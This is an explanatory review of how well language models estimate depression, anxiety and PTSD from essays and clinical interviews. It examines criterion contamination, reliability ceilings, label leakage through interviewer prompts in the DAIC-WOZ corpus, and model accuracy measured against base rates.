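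OpenAI's GPT-4 estimated the nine PHQ-9 scores from each essay, and two psychology experts did the same for 209 of the essays. In that subset, GPT-4's totals correlated with the writers' own PHQ-9 totals at 0.70, and the experts' estimates did so at 0.68. GPT-4's totals correlated with the experts' estimates at 0.81, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.83. GPT-4 therefore estimated the scores about as well as trained people did, and the remaining gap between the estimates and the writers' own scores probably has more to do with what the writers left out than with poor reading. The newer GPT-5 did no better. Its totals correlated with the writers' own at 0.68, and its estimates matched the writers' scores less well than GPT-4's on every symptom.

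### How GPT-4 scored symptoms that nobody mentioned

Few people cover all nine symptoms in a paragraph. GPT-4 judged that 96% of the essays mentioned low mood and 54% mentioned loss of interest, but only 11% mentioned sleep and 6% mentioned suicidal thoughts. On average, a symptom appeared in about a quarter of the essays, but GPT-4 still had to produce a score for all nine.

Ganesan and colleagues told the model to list only the symptoms that the writer clearly stated, quote the words that showed them, and score each from 0 to 3. Next, it had to estimate a score for each remaining symptom from the severity of the ones it had found. It then added up all nine scores.

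In one example, the writer felt overwhelmed by domestic and financial responsibilities, was annoyed with themselves for letting this continue, and avoided talking to people. GPT-4 scored depressed mood at 2, quoting "I feel overwhelmed", and worthlessness or guilt at 2. The writer did not mention sleep, tiredness or appetite, but GPT-4 scored each at 1, on the grounds that stress often affects sleep and eating and that feeling overwhelmed could imply fatigue.

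Scores for symptoms the writers mentioned correlated with the writers' own answers at 0.57 on average, compared with 0.39 for symptoms they did not mention. The gap was widest for suicidal thoughts, where the correlation was 0.75 when writers mentioned them and 0.21 when they did not.

Ganesan and colleagues used regression to predict each score GPT-4 inferred from the scores of the stated symptoms. Low mood and loss of interest had the most influence. When a writer did not mention low mood, GPT-4 inferred it mainly from loss of interest (a coefficient of 0.60), and it inferred loss of interest largely from low mood (0.49). It inferred sleep problems mostly from low mood (0.26). Almost any stated symptom raised its estimate of fatigue, but stated fatigue did little to raise its other estimates, which makes sense because fatigue accompanies so many conditions.

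This is a reasonable way to guess because the symptoms tend to occur together. In the writers' questionnaires, the correlation between any two symptoms was between 0.38 and 0.78. But an inferred score contains no new information about the person. A full profile of nine symptoms can rest on two or three statements and a general idea of what depression is like. A clinician who saw only the profile might think the patient had complained of poor sleep, even if the patient never mentioned it.

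GPT-4's guesses were also too mild. About 40% of the writers reported at least some suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9, but GPT-4 scored only 12% above 0 on that item. About 35% rated their fatigue at 3, the maximum, and GPT-4 gave that rating to 0.4%. The correlation of 0.70 does not reflect this poor calibration, and a clinic that applied the usual cut-off to GPT-4's totals would miss some of the people it most wanted to find.

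### Two interviews with the same 110 people

The essay question covered the same subject and the same two weeks as the PHQ-9, so some of the agreement may come from asking people the same thing twice. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) calls an evaluation a "mirror" when the text consists of answers to the same symptom questions that produced the reference label. Criterion contamination is an older term for an outcome that comes partly from the same information as its predictor. The paper counts the GPT-4 essays as a mirror evaluation too, although the essay question was not a PHQ-9 item.

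Earlier studies could not show how much symptom questions add to a model's accuracy, because studies with and without these questions used different people, labels and models. Li and colleagues held all three constant. They interviewed each of 110 students at an American university, with an average age of 20, in two ways during one visit.

The students first filled in the PHQ-9 on a computer. Clinical psychology trainees then interviewed them about their life history, much as a clinician might at a first appointment. They asked about education and work, relationships, sleep, eating and exercise, physical and mental health history, and finally strengths and plans. A structured interview followed, with ten yes-or-no questions on the DSM-5 criteria for a depressive episode over the past two weeks. The number of "yes" answers, from 0 to 10, was the reference label.

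Three language models then read the transcripts of each interview separately. For every symptom, the model had to look for evidence from the last two weeks, quote it, answer "yes" or "no", and rate its confidence. If the symptom did not come up, the model had to answer "no". The table gives the correlations between the models' totals and the two measures.

| Model | Structured interview, with symptom count | Life history, with symptom count | Structured interview, with PHQ-9 | Life history, with PHQ-9 |
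|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

GPT-4 Turbo reproduced the interviewer's symptom count almost perfectly when it read the structured interview. This was fairly easy, because the students were answering yes-or-no questions and the model mostly had to identify their answers. When it read the life history, it reached 0.57, and the share of the variation in symptom counts that its totals explained (R²) fell from 0.80 to 0.27.

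The advantage of the structured interview disappeared when Li and colleagues compared the models' estimates with scores on the PHQ-9, which the students had filled in separately. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates correlated with the PHQ-9 at 0.53 when based on the structured interview and 0.55 when based on the life history. The interviewer's own symptom count correlated with the PHQ-9 at 0.58, so a model that copied the interviewer perfectly would also have reached 0.58.

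The structured interview results are consistent with a model's total being the interviewer's count plus some unrelated noise. In that case, the total's correlation with the PHQ-9 should be about 0.90 × 0.58 = 0.52, and GPT-4 Turbo's was 0.53. The same calculation for the life history gives 0.57 × 0.58 = 0.33, well below the 0.55 that Li and colleagues found. People's accounts of their lives therefore seem to contain information about their PHQ-9 scores that ten yes-or-no answers do not capture. The calculation is rough because the researchers had the models score the transcripts again, using the PHQ-9 items, for the comparison with the PHQ-9.

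The sample is also too small to establish that the two interviews performed equally well. A correlation of 0.53 in a sample this size has a confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.65, so a moderate difference between the interviews could easily have gone unnoticed. On rank correlations, which depend less on a few people with very high scores, the structured interview kept a lead of 0.06 to 0.11 in all three models. Its advantage shrank a great deal but may not have disappeared.

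The life-history result is still more impressive. A model that read a general conversation agreed with the structured interview (0.57) about as well as the students' own questionnaires did (0.58). Li and colleagues cite conventions in psychology by which a correlation is respectable above 0.30 between different methods of measurement, and above 0.50 between two questionnaires on the same subject. They do not report whether combining the life-history score with the PHQ-9 improved on the PHQ-9 alone.

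GPT-4 Turbo estimated students' total number of symptoms better than it identified individual ones. From the life histories, it got about 79% of the yes-or-no judgements right. But students had on average only 1.83 of the ten symptoms, so answering "no" every time would have been right about 82% of the time. Many false positives occurred when students talked about getting better or about a family history of mental illness, and the model recorded a current symptom. Other errors arose because students' accounts were inconsistent. One student described a healthy appetite in the life history, then reported a change in appetite in the structured interview.

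The life history interview also overlapped with the symptom questions. In 97% of cases, interviewers asked directly about sleep and appetite, both symptoms of depression. When Li and colleagues removed each symptom from the totals in turn, the correlation fell by about 0.04 without sleep and hardly changed without appetite. They did not report removing both together. The two interviews also took place back to back on the same day. If the same trainee conducted both, as seems likely, that trainee scored the symptoms just after hearing the life story.

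The students had mostly mild symptoms, with an average PHQ-9 score of 5.6, and nobody knows whether the same pattern would hold among patients in a clinic. The models' total scores also rose with anxiety and PTSD symptoms, whichever interview they were based on, so the study gives little reason to think that either score measures depression rather than general distress.

### The reliability ceiling

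A correlation of 0.90 is also suspicious because noise in the reference label limits how well any independent measure can predict it. Checking this requires only an estimate of that noise.

Suppose that each of two scores consists of a true part and an error:

X = T + E and Y = U + F

The reliability of X is the share of its variance that comes from the true part, or var(T) / var(X), and the reliability of Y is var(U) / var(Y). If the errors are unrelated to the true parts and to each other, they add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, which is then simply the covariance of T and U. Dividing by the standard deviations (sd) turns it into a correlation:

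corr(X, Y) = cov(T, U) / (sd(X) × sd(Y)) = corr(T, U) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

*A standard for test reliability in group research* gives this result as the attenuation formula and credits it to the psychologist Charles Spearman. The correlation between the true parts cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

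Li and colleagues report an internal consistency (alpha) of 0.66 for the symptom count. Alpha estimates reliability from how consistently people answer the different items. With that reliability, even a model with no error of its own could correlate with the count at no more than √0.66, or about 0.81, but GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.90. Equivalently, R² cannot exceed 0.66 for an independent measure, and GPT-4 Turbo's was 0.80.

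The most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent. A student who has slept badly for weeks may answer "no" to the question about sleep, out of embarrassment or because everyone in the building sleeps badly. The interviewer and the model then both record a 0. Both scores are wrong as measures of depression, but the shared error raises the correlation between them. A model that copied the interviewer's count would correlate with it at 1, however unreliable the count was. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* explains that error can inflate a correlation as well as reduce it, and that Spearman's formula holds only when the errors are uncorrelated.

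The ceiling of 0.81 is approximate. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, describe alpha as a lower bound, so the true reliability may be higher than 0.66. Reliability would have to be at least 0.90², or 0.81, for a correlation of 0.90 to be possible without shared error. According to *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, alpha usually falls short by no more than a few hundredths when the items come close to measuring one thing. The gap can be larger otherwise, and ten questions that range from appetite to guilt may not measure one thing. The 0.90 is also subject to sampling error, and its confidence interval, 0.80 to 0.93, extends just below the ceiling.

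The ceiling also depends on which measure of reliability is used. Li and colleagues measured how well two raters agreed on each of the ten items, and the median was 0.93. The same formula then gives a ceiling of about 0.96, which is above GPT-4 Turbo's 0.90. The two reliability figures differ because they count different things as error. Agreement between raters falls only when they score the same answers differently, so an answer that misrepresents the student's condition doesn't affect it. The model had the same answers as the interviewer, so it is no surprise that it performed much like another rater. The ceiling alone is therefore suggestive evidence of shared error. The drop from 0.90 to 0.57 when the same model read a different conversation with the same people is stronger evidence.

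### A claim about the theoretical upper limit

The ceiling is also relevant to one of the field's best-known results. Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022) reported in *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* that language-based scores were approaching the theoretical upper limit of accuracy. They studied well-being, not depression, but psychologists have cited the result as a reason to replace questionnaires in mental health.

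A total of 608 Americans answered two open questions online, "Overall in your life, are you in harmony or not?" and the same question about being satisfied. They answered each in ten descriptive words and again in a longer text, then filled in two five-item scales, one on harmony in life and one on satisfaction with life. Kjell and colleagues turned the answers into BERT embeddings, trained a regression model to predict the scale scores from them, and tested it on people left out of the training data. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.85 for harmony and 0.80 for satisfaction.

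They compared these figures with three measures of the scales' reliability. For harmony, single items correlated with one another at 0.76 on average, each item correlated with the rest of the scale at 0.84, and scores from people who took the scale twice correlated at 0.71 to 0.77. The language-based figure of 0.85 matches or exceeds all of these.

None of the three is the right ceiling, because the correlation between single items is roughly the reliability of one item. The model was predicting the sum of five items, and errors partly cancel out in a sum. The standard formula for a longer test gives a reliability of 5 × 0.76 / (1 + 4 × 0.76), or about 0.94, for the whole harmony scale. A perfectly reliable predictor could reach a correlation of √0.94, or about 0.97, with that scale. Against this ceiling, 0.85 is a strong result with room for improvement.

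The retest figures are too low for a different reason. If the language score were as reliable as the scale, the formula would put the ceiling at the retest reliability itself, and 0.85 would be above it, which can't happen with independent measures. People took the retest on another occasion, after their mood and perhaps their lives had changed, but they wrote about harmony and filled in the harmony scale within minutes of each other, so whatever affected their judgement that day affected both. They had also just written about whether they were in harmony when the scale asked them to rate statements such as "My lifestyle allows me to be in harmony".

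This is closer to asking people the same question in two formats than to contamination in the strict sense, because the participants chose their own ratings and nobody worked them out from the text. Kjell and colleagues note that their prompts resemble rating scales and suggest that this may explain why they did better than studies of social media. They also write that self-reports are not objective truth and that researchers should next compare the two formats against behaviour or biological markers.

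The study showed that word order matters. For longer texts, a method that ignored context predicted harmony scores with a correlation of 0.47, against 0.74 for BERT. However, the model separated harmony from satisfaction less clearly than the respondents did, which the headline figure does not show. People's actual scores on the two measures correlated at 0.85, but their predicted scores correlated at 0.96.

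*Beyond rating scales* (Kjell, Kjell and Schwartz, 2023), a review arguing that language models could move mental health assessment away from rating scales, repeated the claim about the limit. *From prediction to measurement*, a working draft by Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues, including Oscar Kjell, states that language-based assessments now frequently approach such limits. The draft also reports a finding that favours direct questions. Across 1,181 people and three kinds of text, including outpatients' case histories and social media posts, models carried over from one kind of text to another only when they had been trained on language that specifically targeted depressive symptoms. Answers to direct questions may therefore be good for training a model even if they are poor for testing how much it can infer.

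### The model as a second rater

A mirror evaluation is still useful. Li and colleagues describe it as a test of reliability, in which the model scores the same interview as a second rater. Clinics and drug trials that already conduct structured interviews could have a model rescore every transcript, and a person could then review the interviews where the two scores are far apart.

*LLAMADRS*, posted by Kebe, Girard and colleagues in April 2026, is the largest test of this kind so far. The researchers had 25 open models score 541 interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. In each interview, a trained research assistant asked the questions of the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which covers ten symptoms and runs from 0 to 60. The best models were off by 3.6 to 4 points on average, less than the 6 points the researchers treat as clinically acceptable.

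Models did much better when they rated each symptom separately and a program added up the ratings than when they read the whole interview and gave a total. The average error of Qwen 2.5, a model with 72 billion parameters, fell from 5.5 points to 3.8. Apparent sadness was among the hardest symptoms to score, and the interviewer judges it partly by looking at the patient.

Whether 3.6 points is good enough for a second rater depends on how much two people would differ when rating the same interview. Kebe and colleagues could not measure this because only one person rated each session. The raters had to reach a kappa of at least 0.80 on practice interviews before they started, so the labels are probably fairly consistent. The GPT-4 essay study did compare human raters, and the model agreed with the experts (0.81) nearly as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.83).

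A second rater cannot correct for what the patient leaves out or reduce the time needed to ask the questions. Li and colleagues argue that in general practice, where a doctor must consider several disorders, a structured interview covering all of them would often take longer than the questionnaires it replaced.

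## When the interviewer's questions give the answer away

In the study of 110 students, GPT-4 Turbo nearly reproduced the interviewer's symptom count because it read the same yes-or-no answers. An interview transcript also contains the interviewer's words, and a model can sometimes infer the label from those alone.

### Ellie's 191 prompts

The clearest evidence comes from DAIC-WOZ, part of a corpus that Gratch, Artstein and colleagues presented in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (2014). The 189 participants in DAIC-WOZ were members of the public and US military veterans from the Los Angeles area. They filled in the PHQ-8 and then talked to Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen. "WOZ" stands for "Wizard of Oz", because Ellie seemed automatic but a person in another room chose what she said.

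The operator had 191 prompts to choose from, including questions ("what are you like when you don't get enough sleep?"), reactions ("uh huh", "that's great") and invitations to continue ("could you tell me more about that?"). Everyone who got a given question therefore heard it in the same words. But the operator decided which prompt came next, based partly on what the participant had just said.

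The corpus is officially split into three parts. Researchers fit a model to the training interviews, choose its settings on the development interviews, and should then report its results on the test interviews. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, give the number of depressed participants in the training and development parts. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) gives the totals for the whole corpus, 56 depressed and 133 not, so we can get the number of depressed participants in the test part by subtraction.

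| Part | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 | 77 | 107 |
| Development | 12 | 23 | 35 |
| Test | 14 | 33 | 47 |

The organisers of a research competition originally withheld the test labels, so researchers got used to comparing their systems on the development interviews instead, as Kang, Chou and colleagues explain in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026). In *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning in Depression Severity* (2025), Danylenko and Unold assessed 66 studies that predicted PHQ-8 scores on this corpus and found that only 20 reported results on a held-out test set. Many of the field's published results therefore come from the 35 people in the development interviews, whose labels the researchers had used to tune their models.

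### The same models without the participant

By 2024 several teams had reported better results after giving their models Ellie's prompts along with the participants' answers, and they argued that the prompts supplied context. Burdisso and colleagues suspected that the prompts revealed the label, and tested this by training the same models separately on Ellie's prompts and on the participants' answers.

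The two models were quite different. The Longformer is a relative of BERT that can process long documents, while the other model was a graph network, which represents words and interviews as linked points and ignores word order. The figures are macro-F1 scores on the development interviews.

| Model | Participant's words only | Ellie's prompts only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
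| Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

In the last column, a participant counted as depressed only if the model trained on participants' words and the model trained on Ellie's prompts both flagged them. The score of 0.90 was the highest anyone had reported on this corpus from text alone.

The differences between these scores come from very few people. Only one set of counts fits each pair of published F1 scores, so we can work out how many mistakes each model made. The graph network made five with the participants' words, four with Ellie's prompts and three when the two were combined. The Longformer made nine with the participants' words and five with Ellie's prompts. The difference between 0.85 and 0.88 is one person, which is too little to conclude that Ellie's prompts are more informative than the participants' answers.

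The more surprising result is that two models could often tell whether a person was depressed without reading anything that person said. They read only Ellie's prompts and were right about 30 and 31 of the 35 people, while always answering "not depressed" would have been right about 23.

### A follow-up that only some people hear

The graph network assigns each word a probability of belonging to the depressed group, so Burdisso and colleagues could check which words it relied on and where in the interview they occurred. A network trained on what participants said relied on words scattered across the whole conversation, while one trained on what Ellie said relied mostly on words from one stretch after the halfway point, where Ellie asked about past mental health problems.

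In one interview, Ellie asked the participant, "have you been diagnosed with depression", and the participant described being diagnosed at about age ten. Ellie then asked further questions, including "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop". The network classified this person from four questions in that part of the interview and gave no weight to the question about the diagnosis.

The operator could ask anyone about a diagnosis, but "Do you still go to therapy now" only fits someone who has already mentioned a diagnosis or treatment. When a participant said yes, the operator picked the follow-up, so the answer could be inferred from Ellie's side of the transcript. People with a past diagnosis are more likely than others to score 10 or more on the PHQ-8, so the network learned to treat the follow-up as a sign of depression.

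Burdisso and colleagues tested this by splitting each interview in two. A Longformer trained on only the second half of Ellie's prompts scored 0.84, the same as one trained on all of them. One trained on only the first half, which comes before most of the personal questions, scored 0.60.

Such a model mostly detects a history of diagnosis. The participant in the example had not had therapy since being a teenager, but the PHQ-8 covers only the past two weeks. Such a model therefore has the same weakness as labels taken from diagnoses that people announce on Twitter. A clinic could get much the same information from a form with one question about past diagnoses.

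### An automatic Ellie and an Italian corpus

A single corpus with one set of prompts might be a special case, so *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two more corpora. The paper shares some authors with the earlier study.

E-DAIC keeps the DAIC-WOZ interview format and adds interviews in which software chose Ellie's prompts without a human operator. Its 275 interviews are split into 163 for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing, and all the test interviews come from the automatic version, as Tang, Wang and colleagues note in *SIGMA* (2026). The official transcripts include only the participant's speech, so Watawana and colleagues extracted the audio between the participant's utterances and transcribed it with speech recognition software as the interviewer's side.

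ANDROIDS is an Italian corpus with 116 participants. Clinicians had diagnosed 64 of them with depression, and the other 52 were a comparison group of similar gender, age and education. The interviewer was human and had instructions to prompt as little as possible. The corpus has no transcripts, so the software transcribed both sides of the interviews.

The interviewer's questions gave away the most in ANDROIDS, despite those instructions. A Longformer scored 0.98 when it read only the interviewer's words and 0.79 when it read only the participant's. The graph network scored 0.97 on the interviewer's words and 0.93 on the participant's. These scores are averages over five rounds of training and testing on different participants.

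It is hard to believe that a score of 0.98, obtained from the words of an interviewer who barely speaks, reflects anything clinical. The graph network relied on prompts about the participant's family, the past week and work, and Watawana and colleagues do not explain why those prompts would differ between the two groups. One guess is that the interviewers knew who was a patient and phrased their questions differently, which is a familiar problem in studies that recruit patients and healthy volunteers separately.

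Errors in the transcripts may also be part of the explanation. In one E-DAIC excerpt, Ellie apparently tells a participant "Thanks for watching!" This is very unlikely to be one of the 191 prompts, and speech recognition software is known to produce such phrases from near-silence. Some of the "interviewer" text may therefore reflect the participant's pauses. Watawana and colleagues accept that errors in transcription or speaker labelling could account for part of any difference between the two sides.

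On the E-DAIC development interviews, the models scored nearly the same on the interviewer's words as on the participant's. The Longformer scored 0.65 on the interviewer's words and 0.67 on the participant's, and the graph network scored 0.74 and 0.70.

### From development to test interviews

Watawana and colleagues also scored their models on the test interviews, which the 2024 study could not do. To judge those scores, it helps to know what a model would get by calling everyone "not depressed". On the 47 DAIC-WOZ test interviews, it would be right about 33 people and miss all 14 who are depressed:

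F1, not depressed = 2 × 33 / (2 × 33 + 14) = 66/80 = 0.825

F1, depressed = 0

macro-F1 = (0.825 + 0) / 2 = 0.41

A coin toss would get about 0.48. The table sets both beside the trained models.

| Method | Development (35 people) | Test (47 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer, participant's words | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Longformer, Ellie's prompts | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Graph network, participant's words | 0.85 | 0.59 |
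| Graph network, Ellie's prompts | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Coin toss | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Always "not depressed" | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The graph network's score fell by about 0.25, both with Ellie's prompts and with the participants' words. Watawana and colleagues had tried several configurations of each model and kept the one with the best development score, which favours configurations that happened to suit those 35 people. The original scores, 0.88 from Ellie's prompts and 0.85 from the participants' words, therefore overestimated by a similarly large amount how well the network would do on new participants.

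The Longformer scored 0.68 on the participants' words and 0.53 on Ellie's prompts. Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model which takes meaning and context into account may depend less on the shortcut. That could be right, but the gap amounts to only four people. Judging by the scores, the model reading participants found 7 of the 14 depressed people and the one reading Ellie found 3, with five false alarms each. Kang and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.81 for a test score of 0.67 on 45 of the same interviews, which is wide enough to include both figures. The Longformer trained on Ellie's prompts also scored 0.84 on the development interviews in 2024 but only 0.73 in 2026, so the details of training matter a great deal.

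The best test result came from the Longformer that read the participants' side of the interviews. It classified 35 of 47 people correctly, two more than if it had called everyone "not depressed".

On the E-DAIC test interviews the order reversed, with the Longformer scoring 0.56 on the interviewer's words and 0.40 on the participants'. Tang and colleagues count 21 depressed people among the 56 participants, so always answering "not depressed" would score 0.38, and the Longformer did barely better than that using what the participants said.

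Other models have done far better on the same 56 people. Tang and colleagues trained a system to predict each PHQ-8 item from the participant's words and add up the predictions. The totals had a concordance correlation of 0.75 with the real scores, a measure that works like an ordinary correlation but also penalises predictions that are consistently too high or too low. When the researchers put the interviewer's turns back in, the correlation fell to 0.71 and the average error rose from 3.4 points to 3.8. The fall in the correlation is no bigger than the variation between training runs, so it is only weak evidence that the interviewer's words do harm, but including them didn't improve the predictions. The interviewer's turns also made up a larger share of the test transcripts than of the training ones, and a pattern learned partly from a human operator's choices may not carry over to software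 that chooses differently.

### Follow-ups as clinical evidence

Some researchers would defend giving models the interviewer's words. A clinician asks a follow-up because something in the answer suggested a problem, so the choice of question reflects a judgement that should be useful to a model. Answers can also be hard to interpret without the questions, since "since I was a teenager" could refer to almost anything. Danylenko and Unold found that 28 of the 66 studies they examined gave the interviewer's turns to the model, and 17 others were unclear about whether they had.

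Papers from 2026 still differ in whether they use the interviewer's questions. *HiMA-MDD* (2026), a detection system, uses a list of 85 of Ellie's questions, marked as primary or follow-up, to reconstruct the structure of each interview. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) leaves Ellie's prompts out of its analysis.

Using the interviewer's words is easiest to defend when the interviewer is part of what the researchers want to measure. In *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis*, Shi, Balazia and colleagues (2026) used 106 conversations between interviewers and 38 inpatients with major depression to predict how helpful and comfortable each patient had found the conversation. The interviewer's side of the transcript contributed most to the predictions, which is unsurprising and legitimate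 because the interviewer helped create the experience the patient was rating. The best predictions from the transcripts alone correlated with the patients' ratings at 0.29, compared with 0.37 for the interviewers' own guesses. Averaging an interviewer's guess with a model's prediction raised the correlation to 0.40.

An interviewer's follow-up questions are valid evidence for predicting a depression questionnaire score if the interviewer doesn't know the label in advance, and if interviewers who use the tool choose follow-ups in the same way as those in the training data. But even then, the model is mostly recovering a judgement the interviewer has already made, and a clinician who suspects depression could record that directly.

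The second condition is also fragile. A model that relies on the follow-up would flag far too many people in a clinic where doctors ask every patient about therapy, and almost nobody in a clinic where they never ask. This matters more now that software records and transcribes entire medical visits, as Lin points out, because the clinician's words become part of the model's input. The leak may be smaller for a model not trained on the corpus. The zero-shot models that Lin tested on the interviewer's speech alone had a median AUC of only 0.59.

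Even where both conditions hold, the result doesn't show how depressed people talk, because the models that scored 0.84 and 0.88 were given none of the participants' words. When a model is given both sides of a conversation and scores 0.90, the score alone doesn't show whether the participant's language contributed most of it or hardly any.

### Scoring each side separately

Researchers can test whether the interviewer's words supply context or give the answer away by running the same model on the participant's words, the interviewer's words and both, and reporting all three scores on held-out interviews. If the model does no better than chance on the interviewer's words alone but improves when they are added to the participant's, they are probably supplying context, as their defenders claim. If it does as well on the interviewer's words alone as on the full transcript, its full-transcript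 score is no evidence that it can detect depression from what people say. Danylenko and Unold recommend that researchers state whether they use the interviewer's turns and justify the choice. An interviewer-only score would let readers check that justification without requiring new data.

A participant-only score can still reflect the interviewer's questions. Participants asked the follow-up about therapy talk about therapy in reply, and a model can learn from that. Kang and colleagues, who kept Ellie's words out of their model but used the timing of her turns, warn that the timing may partly reflect which prompts the operator chose. A stricter test would also remove the questions about past diagnosis and treatment, along with the answers to them. Burdisso and colleagues came close to this by training a Longformer on only the first half of what participants said. It scored 0.67, compared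 with 0.72 for the whole interview, so most of what that model learned from the participants did not depend on the questions that gave the answer away.

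## Testing models against clinicians' diagnoses in 555 interviews

In the interviews with Ellie, the prompts could give the answer away and the labels came from a questionnaire. In a cleaner test, everyone would answer the same scripted questions, none of them about symptoms, and the diagnosis would come from a separate clinical interview. In 2026 researchers at Kent State University in Ohio published a benchmark that comes close to this, pairing 555 interviews about people's experiences with diagnoses from the SCID.

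The interviews come from several studies of how adults adjust to difficult or changing circumstances, such as stressful jobs and illness. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) reports that participants in the pooled sample were 18 to 89 years old, with an average age of 39, and about half were women. Their transcripts averaged 2,955 words. Participants had up to three minutes per answer to describe what they had done the day before, a recent difficult experience, how they had coped with it, another unpleasant event and a positive one. A group of community adults instead answered questions about very good and very bad events earlier in life and about times when they felt accepted or rejected.

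Participants could still bring up symptoms themselves, as a patient might in an ordinary conversation. One volunteered that they had told their mother about having really bad anxiety and had started counselling.

Labels of this quality are unusual. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, Bleuze, Fort and colleagues reviewed 201 studies published from 2019 to 2024. Two-thirds used social media posts, and only 64 explicitly mentioned a standard psychiatric tool or classification.

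### Five models and the commoner answer

The Kent State researchers tested three small OpenAI models (GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini), Meta's LLaMA 3 and a DeepSeek model. Each model read the transcripts zero-shot, with a separate prompt for anxiety disorder, major depression, PTSD and any current mental disorder. The depression prompt asked for two or three sentences on whether the participant showed signs of depression, followed by "yes" or "no". It didn't include diagnostic criteria or the rate of depression in the sample.

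According to the SCID, 150 of the 555 people had an anxiety disorder, 125 had PTSD and 81 had major depression. About 52% had at least one current disorder. Always answering "no" would therefore be correct for 405 people on anxiety (73.0%), 430 on PTSD (77.5%) and 474 on depression (85.4%). On whether someone had any disorder, always answering "yes" would be correct about 52% of the time. The table compares these baselines with the models' accuracy.

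| Method | Anxiety | Depression | PTSD | Any disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Always the commoner answer | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.52 |

For anxiety, no model was more accurate than the baseline of always giving the more common answer. Only GPT-4.1 Mini beat the baseline for depression, by about one percentage point, and it beat the baseline for PTSD by nearly four points. On whether someone had any disorder, all five models beat the baseline. The best accuracy on that question was 0.65, the lowest of the four best scores but 13 points above the baseline.

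GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest accuracy on each of the three named disorders and the lowest on whether a person had any disorder. A model that seldom answers "yes" would show this pattern, because "no" is usually right when one person in five has a condition but wrong half the time when half of them do. So the ranking of the models depends partly on how common each condition was in this sample.

### Why missed cases barely affect accuracy

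A model's answers differ from answering "no" for everyone only on the people it flags. Compared with that baseline, each correct flag adds one right answer and each false alarm removes one. The model is therefore more accurate than the baseline only if more than half of its flags are correct, however many cases it misses.

We can check this with an earlier paper from the same group. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 Mini on the same pool of interviews in *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations*, and the model's accuracies for depression and PTSD match those in the benchmark. They also report its sensitivity and F1, which we can use to work out the number of people in each group.

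| GPT-4.1 Mini | Depression | PTSD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 23 | 24 |
| False alarms | 17 | 3 |
| Missed cases | 58 | 101 |
| Sensitivity | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Right answers gained over always "no" | 6 | 21 |

For depression, GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 40 people and was right about 23 of them. Forty coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about two times in five, so there is no good evidence that the model is more accurate than always answering "no". The PTSD result is more convincing because 24 of the model's 27 flags were correct, but it missed four out of five people with PTSD.

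The same paper reports an accuracy of 0.865 for GPT-4.1 Mini on anxiety, which can't be right. The model's reported sensitivity was 0.284, so it missed more than 100 of about 150 cases, and those errors alone would limit its accuracy to about 0.81. The benchmark's figure of 0.72 is more plausible.

Choosing the best value for each measure can also hide the problem. The paper's abstract reports "up to 89% accuracy and 98% recall" (sensitivity) for PTSD, but the two figures come from different models. The 98% recall comes from an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3, which flagged nearly everyone and was 25% accurate. The 89% accuracy comes from a classifier trained on embeddings, which found 29% of the PTSD cases. Its scores fit a test group of 100 people, 14 of whom had PTSD. In such a group, always answering "no" would be 86% accurate.

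*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a meta-analysis of other studies, reports a much higher pooled sensitivity for GPT-4, 0.83, with a specificity of 0.77. But it could combine only a few studies, and they used different reference labels, including symptom scales and written cases. Its prediction interval for sensitivity runs from 0.02 to 1.00, so a new study could find almost any sensitivity, including one as low as the figure for PTSD here.

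### Why the models still beat chance

The MCC, which is 0 for any method that ignores the text, ranged from 0.16 to 0.38 across the models and disorders. For a table of yes/no predictions against yes/no labels, the standard test of whether the two are related is the chi-square test, and its statistic is

chi-square = N × MCC²

where N is the number of people. For the lowest MCC this is 555 × 0.16², or about 14. If the models' answers had nothing to do with the diagnoses, a value that large would turn up about twice in 10,000 times. The highest MCC gives a statistic of about 80, which chance would essentially never produce. With 555 people, any MCC above about 0.08 passes the usual threshold for significance.

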